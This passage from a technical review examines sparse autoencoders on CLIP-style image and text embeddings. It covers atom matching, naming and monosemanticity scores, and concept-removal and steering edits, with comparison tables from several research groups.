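Lee and colleagues match atoms across the two separately trained SAEs, using the correlations between the atoms' weights that they had already computed to compare directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This method does not require an image and its caption to use the same direction.

If image atom 12 matches text atom 305, the text atom takes the number 12, so that the two codes can be compared entry by entry. Renumbering doesn't change either atom's direction, so both SAEs reconstruct exactly as well as before. Each number stands for a pair of directions, one for images and one for text, so this method gives up the idea that a shared concept has a single direction in CLIP's space.

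The matching relies on atoms being active together, and Lee and colleagues caution that this may be less accurate when captions fit their images poorly. A "dog" atom could be matched with one for "leash" if the two words often occur in the same captions. One-to-one matching also gives each active atom at most one partner. An image atom for poor cropping may receive a partner even though text has no equivalent. Papadimitriou and colleagues linked the image atom for surfboards to several text atoms, but it can be matched with only one of them.

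### The cost of one direction

Lee and colleagues argue that a loss encouraging images and text to share atoms necessarily worsens reconstruction if a concept has different directions in the two modalities. They analyse a simplified case with one concept, whose image and text directions are unit vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$. For their baseball pair, $\rho$ was 0.58.

Suppose the concept is present with weight $z$. With separate atoms, the reconstruction is exact but the codes have a dot product of zero. A single atom halfway between the two directions leaves the 21% error calculated earlier, which is $0.21z^2$ in each modality, or $0.42z^2$ in total. Both inputs give this atom a weight of $0.89z$, so the dot product of the codes is $0.79z^2$. In their version of the Iso-Energy loss, which multiplies this dot product by $\lambda$, sharing pays off once $0.79\lambda$ exceeds 0.42.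 The general threshold is

$$\lambda^\star=\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}=\frac{2(1-0.58)}{1+0.58}\approx0.53$$

The best dictionary keeps the directions separate until $\lambda$ exceeds 0.53, then merges them, which adds $0.21\,\mathrm{E}[z^2]$ of reconstruction error per modality. The threshold would be only 0.11 for a concept with a cosine of 0.9, and 1.08 for one with a cosine of 0.3. A moderate $\lambda$ would therefore merge the concepts whose directions are already similar and leave separate those whose directions differ most.

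The group-sparse penalty has two thresholds. If $z$ is constant whenever the concept is present, the baseball directions merge once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.57z$, and the atom turns off for both inputs once $\lambda$ exceeds $1.26z$. Weights in CLIP codes with about 32 active atoms are typically around 0.1, which would put the thresholds near 0.06 and 0.13. Kaushik and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.05$ because larger values turned too many atoms off, which roughly fits these estimates.

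The Iso-Energy threshold fits less well. Dhimoïla and colleagues saw clear effects with a $\beta$ of about $10^{-4}$, thousands of times smaller than 0.53. The two numbers are not on the same scale, because Dhimoïla and colleagues use cosine similarity in their loss rather than the raw dot product. Averaging the reconstruction error over 512 coordinates instead of summing it would also change the threshold by a factor of 512.

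A small reward could also work without merging different directions. When thousands of atoms overlap, many dictionaries reconstruct the data almost equally well, and the reward may only select one of them. The simplified case has one concept and therefore no such alternatives, so it cannot show this effect. The small drop in $R^2$ across the six encoders is consistent with this explanation.

Lee and colleagues also tested the trade-off on artificial embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts, whose image and text directions had a cosine of 0.5. Raising the weight of the Iso-Energy term made the codes more similar but the recovered directions less accurate. Raising the weight of the group-sparse penalty eventually worsened both similarity and accuracy. Matching separate SAEs did better on both measures. However, each artificial image had exactly the same concept weights as its caption, which makes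 matching by correlation easier than with real captions.

### The three methods compared

Lee and colleagues then compared the methods on embeddings from the smaller CLIP model. They trained on 2.8 million CC3M pairs with 32 active atoms, and gave every method the same total number of parameters. For retrieval, they ranked candidates by the cosine similarity between codes. Recall@1 is the share of MSCOCO images or captions for which a correct match ranks first, and the error is the mean squared reconstruction error on MSCOCO.

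| Method | Error | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

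Without matching, the atoms in the separate SAEs are in arbitrary order, so retrieval fails. Matching gives more than twice the recall of the next-best method and keeps the error at its lowest value. The group-sparse penalty increases the error by 17% but does slightly better on ImageNet. The Iso-Energy results varied so much between runs that their lower averages are not good evidence that it hurts performance.

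The ranking changes with the settings. In the next table, each cell gives image-to-text Recall@1 followed by ImageNet accuracy, both in percent.

| Encoder and active atoms | Shared SAE | Iso-Energy | Group-sparse | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller, 16 | 3.0 / 12.6 | 4.2 / 15.3 | 5.1 / 20.3 | 13.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP, smaller, 64 | 9.8 / 15.0 | 9.0 / 16.3 | 11.8 / 33.0 | 11.2 / 19.3 |
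| OpenCLIP, smaller, 32 | 8.9 / 18.7 | 9.2 / 18.9 | 10.1 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 29.2 |
| CLIP, larger, 32 | 18.2 / 38.9 | 16.8 / 39.4 | 14.2 / 45.0 | 22.6 / 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP, larger, 32 | 26.5 / 50.9 | 27.1 / 50.3 | 23.7 / 53.9 | 27.4 / 42.4 |

The case for separate dictionaries is strongest for small encoders and short codes. Going from 32 to 64 active atoms lowered matching's recall from 16.0% to 11.2%, while the other methods improved. The additional atoms have smaller weights, and perhaps less reliable partners. On the larger encoders, an ordinary shared SAE already does much better, and the matched SAEs fall behind it on ImageNet. This agrees with Dhimoïla and colleagues, who found that bimodal atoms played a larger part in standard SAEs for the larger CLIP and OpenCLIP models than for the smaller ones.

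It is less clear why matching does better at retrieval and the group-sparse penalty at classification. One possible reason is that matching relies on web captions, which describe whole scenes, whereas class names are short labels and may activate different text atoms.

### Why the Iso-Energy results differ

Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the Iso-Energy term improved the multimodal measures for every encoder they tested, but Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit from it. Both groups tested the smaller CLIP model, so the choice of encoder alone does not explain the difference.

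The first difference is the type of SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues added the term to a matching pursuit SAE, which relied heavily on unimodal atoms for this model without the term. Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, where there may have been less of this reliance to correct.

The strength of the term may also differ. Lee and colleagues write the loss with raw codes rather than normalised ones, and because weights in CLIP codes are well below 1, the same coefficient can give a weaker reward. This could matter because the useful range of $\beta$ on CLIP covered only about a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction error rose only from 0.090 to 0.091, which is consistent with the term being too weak to have much effect.

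Finally, the two groups measured different things. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested retrieval with rebuilt embeddings, where different atoms can still add to the similarity if they point in similar directions. Lee and colleagues compared the codes, where an atom contributes only if both codes use it. In the earlier surfboard example, the rebuilt image and caption had a dot product of 0.22, although their codes had a dot product of zero. A dictionary can therefore do well on the first test and fail the second. Training matching pursuit and TopK SAEs with the same normalised loss, then scoring each on both its codes and its rebuilt embeddings, would separate these explanations.

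Differences in training can matter as much as the choice of method. Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE on CC3M with 8,192 atoms, 32 of them active, and it reached 30.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The same kind of SAE trained by Lee and colleagues, with the same size, sparsity and training data, reached 15.7%. Kaushik and colleagues used a CLIP model that divides images into smaller patches, but the two models' original embeddings differ far less in accuracy. The 14.6-point gap between the SAEs is larger than the gain from the group-sparse penalty in either case, which was 5.1 points for Kaushik and colleagues and 10.9 for Lee and colleagues.

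## Naming atoms and testing the names

An SAE produces directions and weights, and people have to supply the names. Calling an atom "dog" could mean that the inputs that activate it are alike, that someone who knows the name could predict which inputs activate it, or that it responds to every dog. Most published evidence addresses only whether the inputs are alike. But unless the atom responds to every dog, its inactivity doesn't show that a photograph contains no dog.

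### Looking at examples

The most direct way to name an atom is to look at the inputs that give it the largest weights. Rao and colleagues call one atom "asleep", and its strongest images in four datasets that the SAE had not trained on showed several species asleep. Zaigrajew and colleagues call another atom "smile", and its strongest captions all contained a form of that word, including one about a footballer who was "all smiles" after signing a contract. These atoms are not typical, because both were among the best matches to their names.

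The inputs that activate an atom most strongly are a tiny sample of all the inputs that activate it. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), showed people the 16 strongest photographs for each atom, chosen from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. One of their dictionaries has 3,072 atoms, with about 20 active per image, so an average atom is active for about 8,300 photographs, and the top 16 are 0.2% of them. If those 16 are close-ups of koalas but the other activating photographs show all kinds of grey, furry animals, "koala" is too narrow a name for the atom. Drawing examples from the whole range of weights would reveal the error.

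A language model, instead of a person, can examine a set of inputs that activate an atom and describe what they share in a word or phrase. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest this for atoms that no single word fits. But if the model is given only the strongest inputs, it has the same biased sample as a person would, and it will usually produce a description even when the inputs have little in common. A test like Paulo and Belrose's, which checks whether a description predicts activation, can expose such descriptions.

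### Choosing the nearest word

Atoms in a CLIP dictionary lie in the same space as text embeddings, which allows a cheaper method. Rao and colleagues embed a vocabulary $V$ of 20,000 common English words and give each atom $d_i$ the word whose text embedding $t_v$ is closest:

$$\text{name}_i=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \cos(d_i,\,t_v)$$

Their SAE has no offset, so if an image's code contained only atom $i$, the rebuilt embedding would point along $d_i$. Naming the atom is then the same as zero-shot classification of that embedding, with the vocabulary as the list of classes, and requires no example images.

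It also returns a word for any direction, however poor the match, so the name alone doesn't show whether the match is good. If the 20,000 word embeddings were spread evenly over a 1,024-dimensional space, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.13 with its nearest word.

Rao and colleagues showed how much an atom's name depends on the vocabulary. Two of their atoms were both named "bridge". When they added longer phrases to the vocabulary, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A user who saw only "prague" would reasonably think that the atom represented a city. The same problem may explain why "toaster" was one of the main atoms for a photograph of a junkyard. Rao and colleagues attributed this to the corroded surfaces. If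 they are right, a name like "worn metal" would be more accurate.

The modality gap causes a different kind of error, because the method compares an atom learned from images with the embeddings of words. Take the perpendicular directions from the earlier example of closing the gap, with $s$ now for dogs, $p$ for images in general and $q$ for texts in general. Suppose an atom for dogs and two words have these directions:

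- atom: 0.6$s$ + 0.8$p$
- "dog": 0.6$s$ + 0.8$q$
- "photo": 0.5$p$ + 0.87$q$

The atom's cosine is 0.36 with "dog" and 0.40 with "photo", so the method names it "photo". It would also give that name to any other atom with as large a share of $p$. Bhalla and colleagues found such words, like "closeup" and "flickr", in the average image embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues centre images and texts separately before training, which removes most of $p$ and $q$. Centring doesn't help when the content itself has different directions in images and text, as with the baseball atoms of Lee and colleagues, whose cosine was only 0.58.

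### Explaining a blonde-hair classifier

Naming errors matter most when someone uses the names to explain a decision. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to recognise blonde hair. The classifier is a direction $\theta$, and a portrait with embedding $x$ counts as blonde if $\theta\cdot x$ is large. Leaving out the offset, a sparse code splits this score into one term per atom:

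$$\theta\cdot x\approx\sum_i z_i\,(\theta\cdot d_i)$$

Kaushik and colleagues ranked the atoms by $\theta\cdot d_i$ and named each one with the nearest word or phrase from SpLiCE's list. With a standard TopK SAE, the top seven names included "golden retriever", "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With their group-sparse penalty and masking, which make images and captions share atoms, most of the names referred to blonde people, such as "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", though "golden retriever" still appeared. "Girl" and "woman" suggested that the classifier relies partly on gender, which is known to correlate with blond hair in CelebA.

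Kaushik and colleagues attribute the difference to naming, which works better when an atom responds to both images and text. That is plausible, but their ranking leaves out the weight $z_i$. An atom that no portrait activates contributes nothing to any decision, however large $\theta\cdot d_i$ is. The classifier was trained only on faces, so nothing pushed its dot product with a cactus direction towards zero. "Cactus" could therefore be the correct name of an irrelevant atom, while "golden retriever" could be informative, because a direction for golden fur may overlap with one for blonde hair.

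Multiplying $\theta\cdot d_i$ by the difference in average weight between blonde and other portraits would remove the inactive atoms. The images that activate the remaining atoms would then show which names are wrong. The more sensible list needs the same check, since names that match expectations are easy to accept.

### How many atoms pass a naming test

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to filter out bad names automatically. They accept an atom only if it meets three conditions:

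- Its cosine with its word is above 0.42.
- That cosine is more than twice its cosine with the second-best word.
- It keeps only one name, the word with the highest similarity.

They also checked the top words for each accepted atom by hand. Their summary mentions more than 120 concepts, which is few compared with the size of the dictionaries. The table shows how many atoms met all three conditions, with the share of the dictionary in brackets. The Matryoshka row uses the version that favours sparser codes.

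| SAE | 6,144 atoms | 12,288 atoms | 24,576 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strongest penalty | 97 (1.6%) | 31 (0.3%) | 16 (0.1%) |
| TopK, $k=32$ | 216 (3.5%) | 197 (1.6%) | 203 (0.8%) |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 134 (2.2%) | 126 (1.0%) | 127 (0.5%) |
| Matryoshka | 140 (2.3%) | 132 (1.1%) | 121 (0.5%) |

At least 96% of the atoms in each of these dictionaries have no validated name. With the weakest ReLU penalty, which allows the most active atoms, the numbers of atoms with validated names fell to 8, 2 and 0.

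Some atoms fail because of the vocabulary rather than their meaning. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfect atom for the colour would probably have similar cosines with all three and fail the second condition. In the smallest Matryoshka dictionary, the second condition removed 97 of the 237 atoms that met the other two. The vocabulary also contains only single words, which makes atoms that need a phrase harder to name. The true share of nameable atoms could therefore be much higher than 2 or 3%.

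The cosine threshold is also hard to interpret, because the scores depend on whether the SAE's offset is subtracted from the word embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues first subtracted it, as the dictionary equation suggests. The cosines between words and their closest atoms then clustered around 0.1, with the highest between 0.15 and 0.2. For comparison, the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given word. Without the subtraction, good matches scored above 0.42, and more than 95% of words kept the same closest atom. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the higher scores because manual checks suggested that the lower ones understated good matches. But the offset is the same for every word, so keeping it raises the cosines without adding information about which word fits.

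In two of the SAEs, most of the largest weights belonged to atoms without accepted names. On ImageNet's validation photographs, the TopK SAE with $k=32$ produced 113 weights above 15, on a scale where embeddings have an average length of about 28, and only 6 of those weights belonged to atoms with accepted names. For the Matryoshka SAE, it was 8 of 21. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs use these strong atoms for complex combinations.

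### Scoring the likeness of inputs

Leaving names aside makes it possible to score every atom. Pach and colleagues use a second image encoder to judge whether the images that activate an atom are alike. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the atom:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

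Here $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ under the second encoder. The weight $a_n$ is the atom's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a rarely active atom could then never score close to 1, as some do.)

Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The three pairs get weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so the score is 0.415 divided by 0.65, or 0.64. A plain average of the three similarities would be 0.33. The score covers all activating images, but weak activations count for little, so it shares some of the bias that comes from looking only at the strongest examples.

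Pach and colleagues trained SAEs with 20 active atoms on embeddings of ImageNet photographs. With the second encoder as judge, the table gives average scores for Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries, trained on the final embeddings, and for the embeddings' own coordinates.

| Encoder | Judge | Own coordinates | Expansion 1 | Expansion 4 | Expansion 16 | Expansion 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
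| CLIP | DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CLIP | smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

SAE atoms score higher than coordinates in every case, even with an expansion factor of 1. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself separates concepts, even without extra atoms. However, an average of 0.23 is far below the 0.9 they report for atoms whose strongest images all show koalas or all show hockey.

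The paper's main results table gives only the best atom's score in each dictionary. That score reaches 1.00 with an expansion factor of 64, but probably in large part by chance. With 49,152 atoms, about 22 of them active per image, an average atom is active for only about 23 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and many atoms must be active for far fewer. An atom that responds only to two nearly identical pictures scores close to 1. The lowest scores also fell from 0.01 to −0.12 as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect from small samples.

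### A baseline that cannot score well

The comparison with CLIP's own coordinates is less informative than it looks. A coordinate has a positive or negative value for every image, so rescaling puts most images near the middle of the range and gives nearly every pair a similar weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of all pairs of images, whatever the coordinate represents. An SAE atom, by contrast, has a weight of zero for most images, so those images drop out of the average. The coordinates' scores fit this explanation. They averaged 0.0135 under DINOv2, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and 0.48 under the smaller CLIP, about the same as the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured between random pairs of CLIP image embeddings.

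Rao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by showing people the images that most strongly activated coordinates as well as atoms. They sorted the atoms by cosine similarity to their names, sampled from the top, middle and bottom, and took the images from ImageNet, CC3M and the scene collection Places365. Participants judged whether the images shared a meaning and, if so, whether the name fitted it. Atoms did clearly better than coordinates on both questions. But the atoms least similar to their names scored poorly on shared meaning, and some atoms whose images did share a meaning had the wrong name.

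A stricter baseline would be a random dictionary. Images whose embeddings point strongly in the same random direction are more alike than images picked at random, because they share that direction. If centred embeddings varied evenly in 50 dimensions, the 16 images out of 50,000 that project most strongly onto a random direction would have an average cosine of about 0.27 with one another. With 768 dimensions, it would be 0.02. CLIP embeddings vary more along some directions than others, so the figure for them has to be measured. Pach and colleagues do not compare their SAEs with random directions made equally sparse, so it isn't clear how much of the score comes from learning the atoms.

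An untrained encoder would be another control. A network with random weights still gives similar pictures similar vectors, so an SAE trained on its embeddings could find atoms that group look-alike images. If those atoms scored as highly as CLIP's, the score would be weak evidence about what CLIP had learned from captions.

### What a high score rewards

The similarity of the images an atom responds to doesn't always indicate whether the atom represents a concept. An atom for "red" should respond to red cars, red flowers and red jackets. The second encoder would give these pictures dissimilar embeddings because they differ in everything except colour, so the atom would get a low score despite being easy to name. An atom that responded only to studio portraits with the same grey background would get a high score, although few people would call that a concept.

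Two of Pach and colleagues' own experiments provide similar evidence. When they allowed only one active atom per image, the average score was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for 20 active atoms and 0.07 for 50. $R^2$ rose from 0.31 with one active atom to 0.75 with 50. An SAE with one active atom assigns each photograph to a single group, which is closer to clustering than to dividing an embedding into parts. It would put a photograph of a dog in the snow in a group for dogs, a group for snow, or a group for dogs in the snow.

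For the other experiment, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They matched the sizes of its nested groups to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. Atoms in the smallest group, which should be the most general, had an average score of 0.06, while those added last, which should be the most specific, averaged 0.24. For each pair of an atom's 16 strongest images, the researchers also found the lowest taxonomic level the two species shared. This level was mostly more specific for later groups. The score therefore favours specific atoms, and choosing a dictionary by its average score could lose general atoms such as "plant".

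If the judge model also places rulers close to mobile phones, an atom that mixes the two will appear to have one meaning. DINOv2 is a relatively independent judge of CLIP because it learned from images without captions, so it cannot have picked up the same mistaken associations between pictures and words. A smaller CLIP model is more likely to share them.

This matters for the version of the score that Kaushik and colleagues developed for two modalities. It compares the images that activate an atom with the texts that activate it:

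$$\text{MMS}=\frac{\sum_{n,m}z_n w_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n,m}z_n w_m}$$

Here $z_n$ is the atom's weight on image $n$, $w_m$ is its weight on text $m$, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity between that image and text under a second dual encoder. An atom that only one modality activates scores zero. The method needs no matched pairs, and it scores each atom, whereas the bridge score applies to pairs of atoms. On CC3M, a large share of a standard SAE's atoms scored zero. The group-sparse penalty and masking produced many more atoms that scored above CLIP's own coordinates. Results were similar for music and text.

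Another OpenAI CLIP model, trained on the same 400 million pairs, judged the images. If web captions often mention dolls beside pictures of kimonos, both models may give the two similar embeddings, and an atom that confuses them would score well. The score also doesn't measure how evenly an atom is shared between the two modalities, so an atom can score highly with a single fitting caption.

### Whether people agree with the score

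Pach and colleagues tested their score against human judgment on 1,000 pairs of atoms and coordinates from CLIP and SigLIP. For each pair, participants saw two grids, each showing the 16 photographs that most strongly activated one member of the pair, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers decided each pair. The 71 participants were recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned two cents per answer.

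The majority picked the atom with the higher score in 79% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 96% when they differed by 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers deliberately included pairs with large differences, but in a typical dictionary, where scores have a standard deviation of about 0.19, two atoms picked at random differ by roughly 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score only about 70% of the time. The score is good at separating very consistent atoms from very mixed ones, but less reliable for ranking ordinary atoms. Using the smaller CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the judge gave similar agreement.

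The participants never saw a name and judged only the images with the strongest activations, so their agreement doesn't show whether the weaker activations fit. In the preference studies of SpLiCE and CEDAR, people did see words, but they judged which explanation they preferred or whether the words were relevant to an image. A word can be relevant to an image without describing the atom that produced it. Of these research groups, only Rao and colleagues asked people whether an atom's name fitted the images that activate it.

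### From likeness to coverage

Testing whether a name predicts an atom's activation requires inputs that were not used to choose the name, including some that don't activate the atom. Someone who sees only the name guesses which inputs activate the atom, and the score is the share of correct guesses. This is a much harder test for the name "koala" than looking at the 16 photographs that activate the atom most strongly, because the test inputs also include some that activate it only weakly.

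Even a good result would not show that the atom is active for every instance of the concept it is named after. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show a dog, and an atom named "dog" is active for 100 photographs, 95 of which show dogs. The test set contains these 100 photographs and 100 picked at random from those where the atom is inactive. Someone who guesses "active" whenever a photograph shows a dog would be right for 95 of the first group and about 96 of the second, because only about 4% of the inactive photographs show dogs. The accuracy is over 95%, even though the atom is active for only 19% of the dog photographs.

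Absorption produces atoms that cover only part of a concept, and so does splitting a concept between several atoms. Pach and colleagues found that only about 1 in 4,700 pairs of atoms shared any of the 16 images that activated each atom most strongly. They take this as a sign that atoms represent different concepts. But two atoms that split dogs by breed would also share no images, and neither would cover the whole concept of a dog.

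Measuring coverage requires a collection in which people have labelled every instance of a concept. Rao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs with labelled attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, dropped atoms that were too far from any attribute, and merged atoms with the same name, which should reduce the effect of splitting. The Jaccard index was 18.3%. This is the number of cases where both atoms and labels indicate that an attribute is present, divided by the number where at least one of them does. The "dog" atom in the example would score 19%, so an atom can score low even if it is almost always right when active.

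Selecting images directly by their CLIP similarity to each attribute's name scored only 22.0%, and an earlier method scored 15.7% in a similar test. Much of the disagreement with the labels therefore seems to come from CLIP or the labels, and a smaller part from the atoms and their names.

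## Editing atoms and predicting from them

Researchers can also test an atom by changing its weight and decoding the altered code. If an atom stands for glasses, setting its weight to zero in the code for a portrait of someone wearing glasses should give roughly the embedding of the same portrait without them. Looking at examples only shows when an atom is active, whereas the result of an edit also depends on the atom's direction, which is what it adds to the embedding. Removal also tests coverage, because it fails wherever the concept is present but the atom is inactive. A successful edit changes the named property and leaves others unchanged, so a test has to measure the named property and at least one other.

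### What an edit changes

Suppose an edit changes the weight of atom $i$ from $z_i$ to $v$. Decoding gives the old reconstruction plus $(v-z_i)\,d_i$. The reconstruction error $r=x-\hat{x}$ can then be left out or added back. Adding it back gives

$$x'=x+(v-z_i)\,d_i$$

Changing one atom's coefficient, decoding, and adding the reconstruction error back moves the original embedding along that atom and changes nothing else. Leaving the error out also discards everything the dictionary missed, so the fair comparison is with the unedited reconstruction, not the original embedding.

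If an edit raises every weight by the same amount, the code cancels out of this formula, and steering is just adding a fixed vector. Removal still requires the code, because the code determines how much to subtract from each embedding.

Removing a concept's atom can leave information about the concept in other atoms or in the reconstruction error. Suppose a linear classifier gives a portrait a glasses score of 0.30, of which 0.15 comes from the "glasses" atom, 0.10 from related atoms and 0.05 from the error. Setting the "glasses" atom to zero lowers the score to 0.15 if the error is added back and to 0.10 if it is left out. Leaving the error out removes more of the information about glasses, but it may also remove details of the hair or background.

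A more accurate SAE shifts this problem from the error to the atoms. The TopK SAE that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained on CLIP leaves 22% of the variance in the error. The Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues leaves less than 1%, but it uses about a thousand atoms per photograph, and many of them could each carry a little information about glasses.

No further layers process a final embedding, so the effect of an edit on a linear classifier can be calculated directly. If an edit changes atom $i$'s activation from $z_i$ to $v$ and the reconstruction error is added back, the classifier's score changes by $(v-z_i)(\theta\cdot d_i)$, where $\theta$ is the classifier's direction and $d_i$ is the atom's direction. This ignores any rescaling of the embedding to length 1. The same formula gives the side effect on another classifier, such as one for gender, so an edit is selective only if the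 atom is nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent everything else.

### Removing glasses from portraits

Bhalla and colleagues tested concept removal on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. They set the SpLiCE weights for words such as "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then classified the portraits by gender and by whether the person wore glasses. They used both zero-shot classification on the rebuilt embeddings and a linear classifier trained on the codes. Neither method adds the reconstruction error back.

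| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE without glasses words | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on the codes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe without glasses words | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Judging how complete the removal is requires knowing chance accuracy, which is 0.5 if half of the test portraits show glasses. Bhalla and colleagues do not state the proportion, but the drop to 0.59 suggests a balanced test set. Deleting the glasses words should push a classifier towards answering "no glasses". Most people in CelebA wear none, so in an ordinary sample a classifier that always gave that answer would be right far more than half the time.

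On that assumption, the edit removed half of the zero-shot classifier's above-chance accuracy for glasses and about three quarters of the probe's. For gender, it removed 2% and 10%. The edit is selective, but Bhalla and colleagues overstate its success by calling it surgical, because the zero-shot classifier still recognises many of the glasses.

Since the rebuilt embeddings leave out the error, the surviving information must be in the other words. The zero-shot score sums contributions from every word that overlaps with "glasses". The probe was trained with an L1 penalty, so it probably relied on fewer words, which would explain why the deletion reduced its performance more.

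Even 0.59 may overstate how much information the edit removed, because the probe was trained before the edit. A new probe trained on the edited codes could learn to use indirect clues, such as words associated with age or reading. The removal would be complete only if this new probe did no better than chance. Training another probe on the reconstruction error alone would show how much information the dictionary had missed before the edit.

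### Raising an atom

Zaigrajew and colleagues used edits to look for bias in a classifier. They trained a single-layer gender classifier on the CLIP embeddings of CelebA, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.99. They then raised the atoms they had named "bearded", "glasses" and "blondes" in a portrait's code and passed the decoded embedding to the classifier. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, while raising "blondes" moved it towards female. The published examples are one portrait of a woman and one of a man. Across the dataset, the atoms' weights showed the same associations with the classifier's predictions, though the association for "glasses" was weaker.

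Raising an atom by a given amount changes a linear classifier's score equally for every portrait, provided that nothing rescales the embeddings, so using only two portraits is less of a limitation than it seems. But this also means the edit is better evidence of the classifier's direction than of its decisions on real portraits. An atom that no portrait activates could still change the score, like the "cactus" atom in the blonde-hair example, so the comparison across the dataset is the stronger evidence.

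As the weights rose, the predicted probabilities levelled off, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that these plateaus help measure the strength of each association. Without rescaling, increasing the weight of any atom that overlaps with the classifier's direction eventually pushes the probability to 0 or 1. If embeddings are rescaled to a fixed length, a very large edit makes them all point along the atom, so the plateau is the classifier's output for that atom alone. The slope at realistic weights would be more informative about the strength of the association.

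Realistic weights matter for image search too. Starting from a picture of an Irish police vehicle, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the weight of the "germany" atom from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. The original picture remained the closest match, but the second closest became a German police vehicle, so the edit changed the country and kept the type of object. However, photographs very rarely produce weights above 15, and embeddings on this scale have an average length of about 28, so the edit was about as large as the embedding itself.

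### Combining an image with a text

A search system might let a user submit a picture and describe what should be different. Dhimoïla and colleagues give the example of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue", where the system should find a sapphire. The usual approach is to add the two embeddings, but they encode the text with their aligned SAE, keep only its bimodal atoms, and add the result to the image embedding.

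The earlier modality-gap example, with its image-only direction $p$ and text-only direction $q$, shows why this could help. Adding an image embedding and a text embedding gives a query that contains both $p$ and $q$, which no real image embedding does. Dropping the unimodal atoms removes $q$ from the text embedding, so the query is more like an image embedding.

To measure this, Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the distance from each query to its tenth-nearest image with the same distance for real images. Their out-of-distribution score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for the smaller CLIP model, from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2, and by 0.15 to 0.29 for the other four encoders. If this is the usual score for such tests, it is the probability that a random query is farther from the images than a random real image, and 0.5 would mean no difference. On that reading, the edited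 queries are closer to the image distribution but not inside it, contrary to what Dhimoïla and colleagues claim.

Making an embedding more like an image embedding does not necessarily improve search results. In the simplified example, $q$ is perpendicular to every image embedding, so removing it does not change the order of the results. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested retrieval on FashionIQ, where each query combines a picture of clothing with a description of how the target differs. They mention improved retrieval in their abstract, but when discussing the experiment they claim only that performance did not get worse.

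This edit tests the division of atoms into bimodal and unimodal, but not the name of any one atom. CLIP also gives a word and its negation similar embeddings, so the text "is not red but blue" may activate an atom for red. Lowering a "red" atom and raising a "blue" one would avoid this problem and test both names.

### Steering towards 80 kinds of object

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test of single atoms, using the 80 object categories of MSCOCO. For each category, they picked the text atom whose average weight differed most between captions that mention the object and randomly chosen captions that do not. They then added the direction of the matching image atom to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. They counted an edit as successful if the images closest to the edited embedding contained the object.

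Separate SAEs for images and text, matched after training, gave better results than shared SAEs trained with either the group-sparse penalty or the Iso-Energy term. This fits the finding that a concept's image and text directions can be far apart. In a shared SAE, the atom that best separates the captions may respond mainly to text, so its direction may work poorly for editing image embeddings.

The scores measure only whether the object appears in the retrieved images, not whether anything else from the original photograph remains. If the edit adds $\alpha d$ to an embedding $x$, the search ranks each image $y$ by

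$$x\cdot y+\alpha\,(d\cdot y)$$

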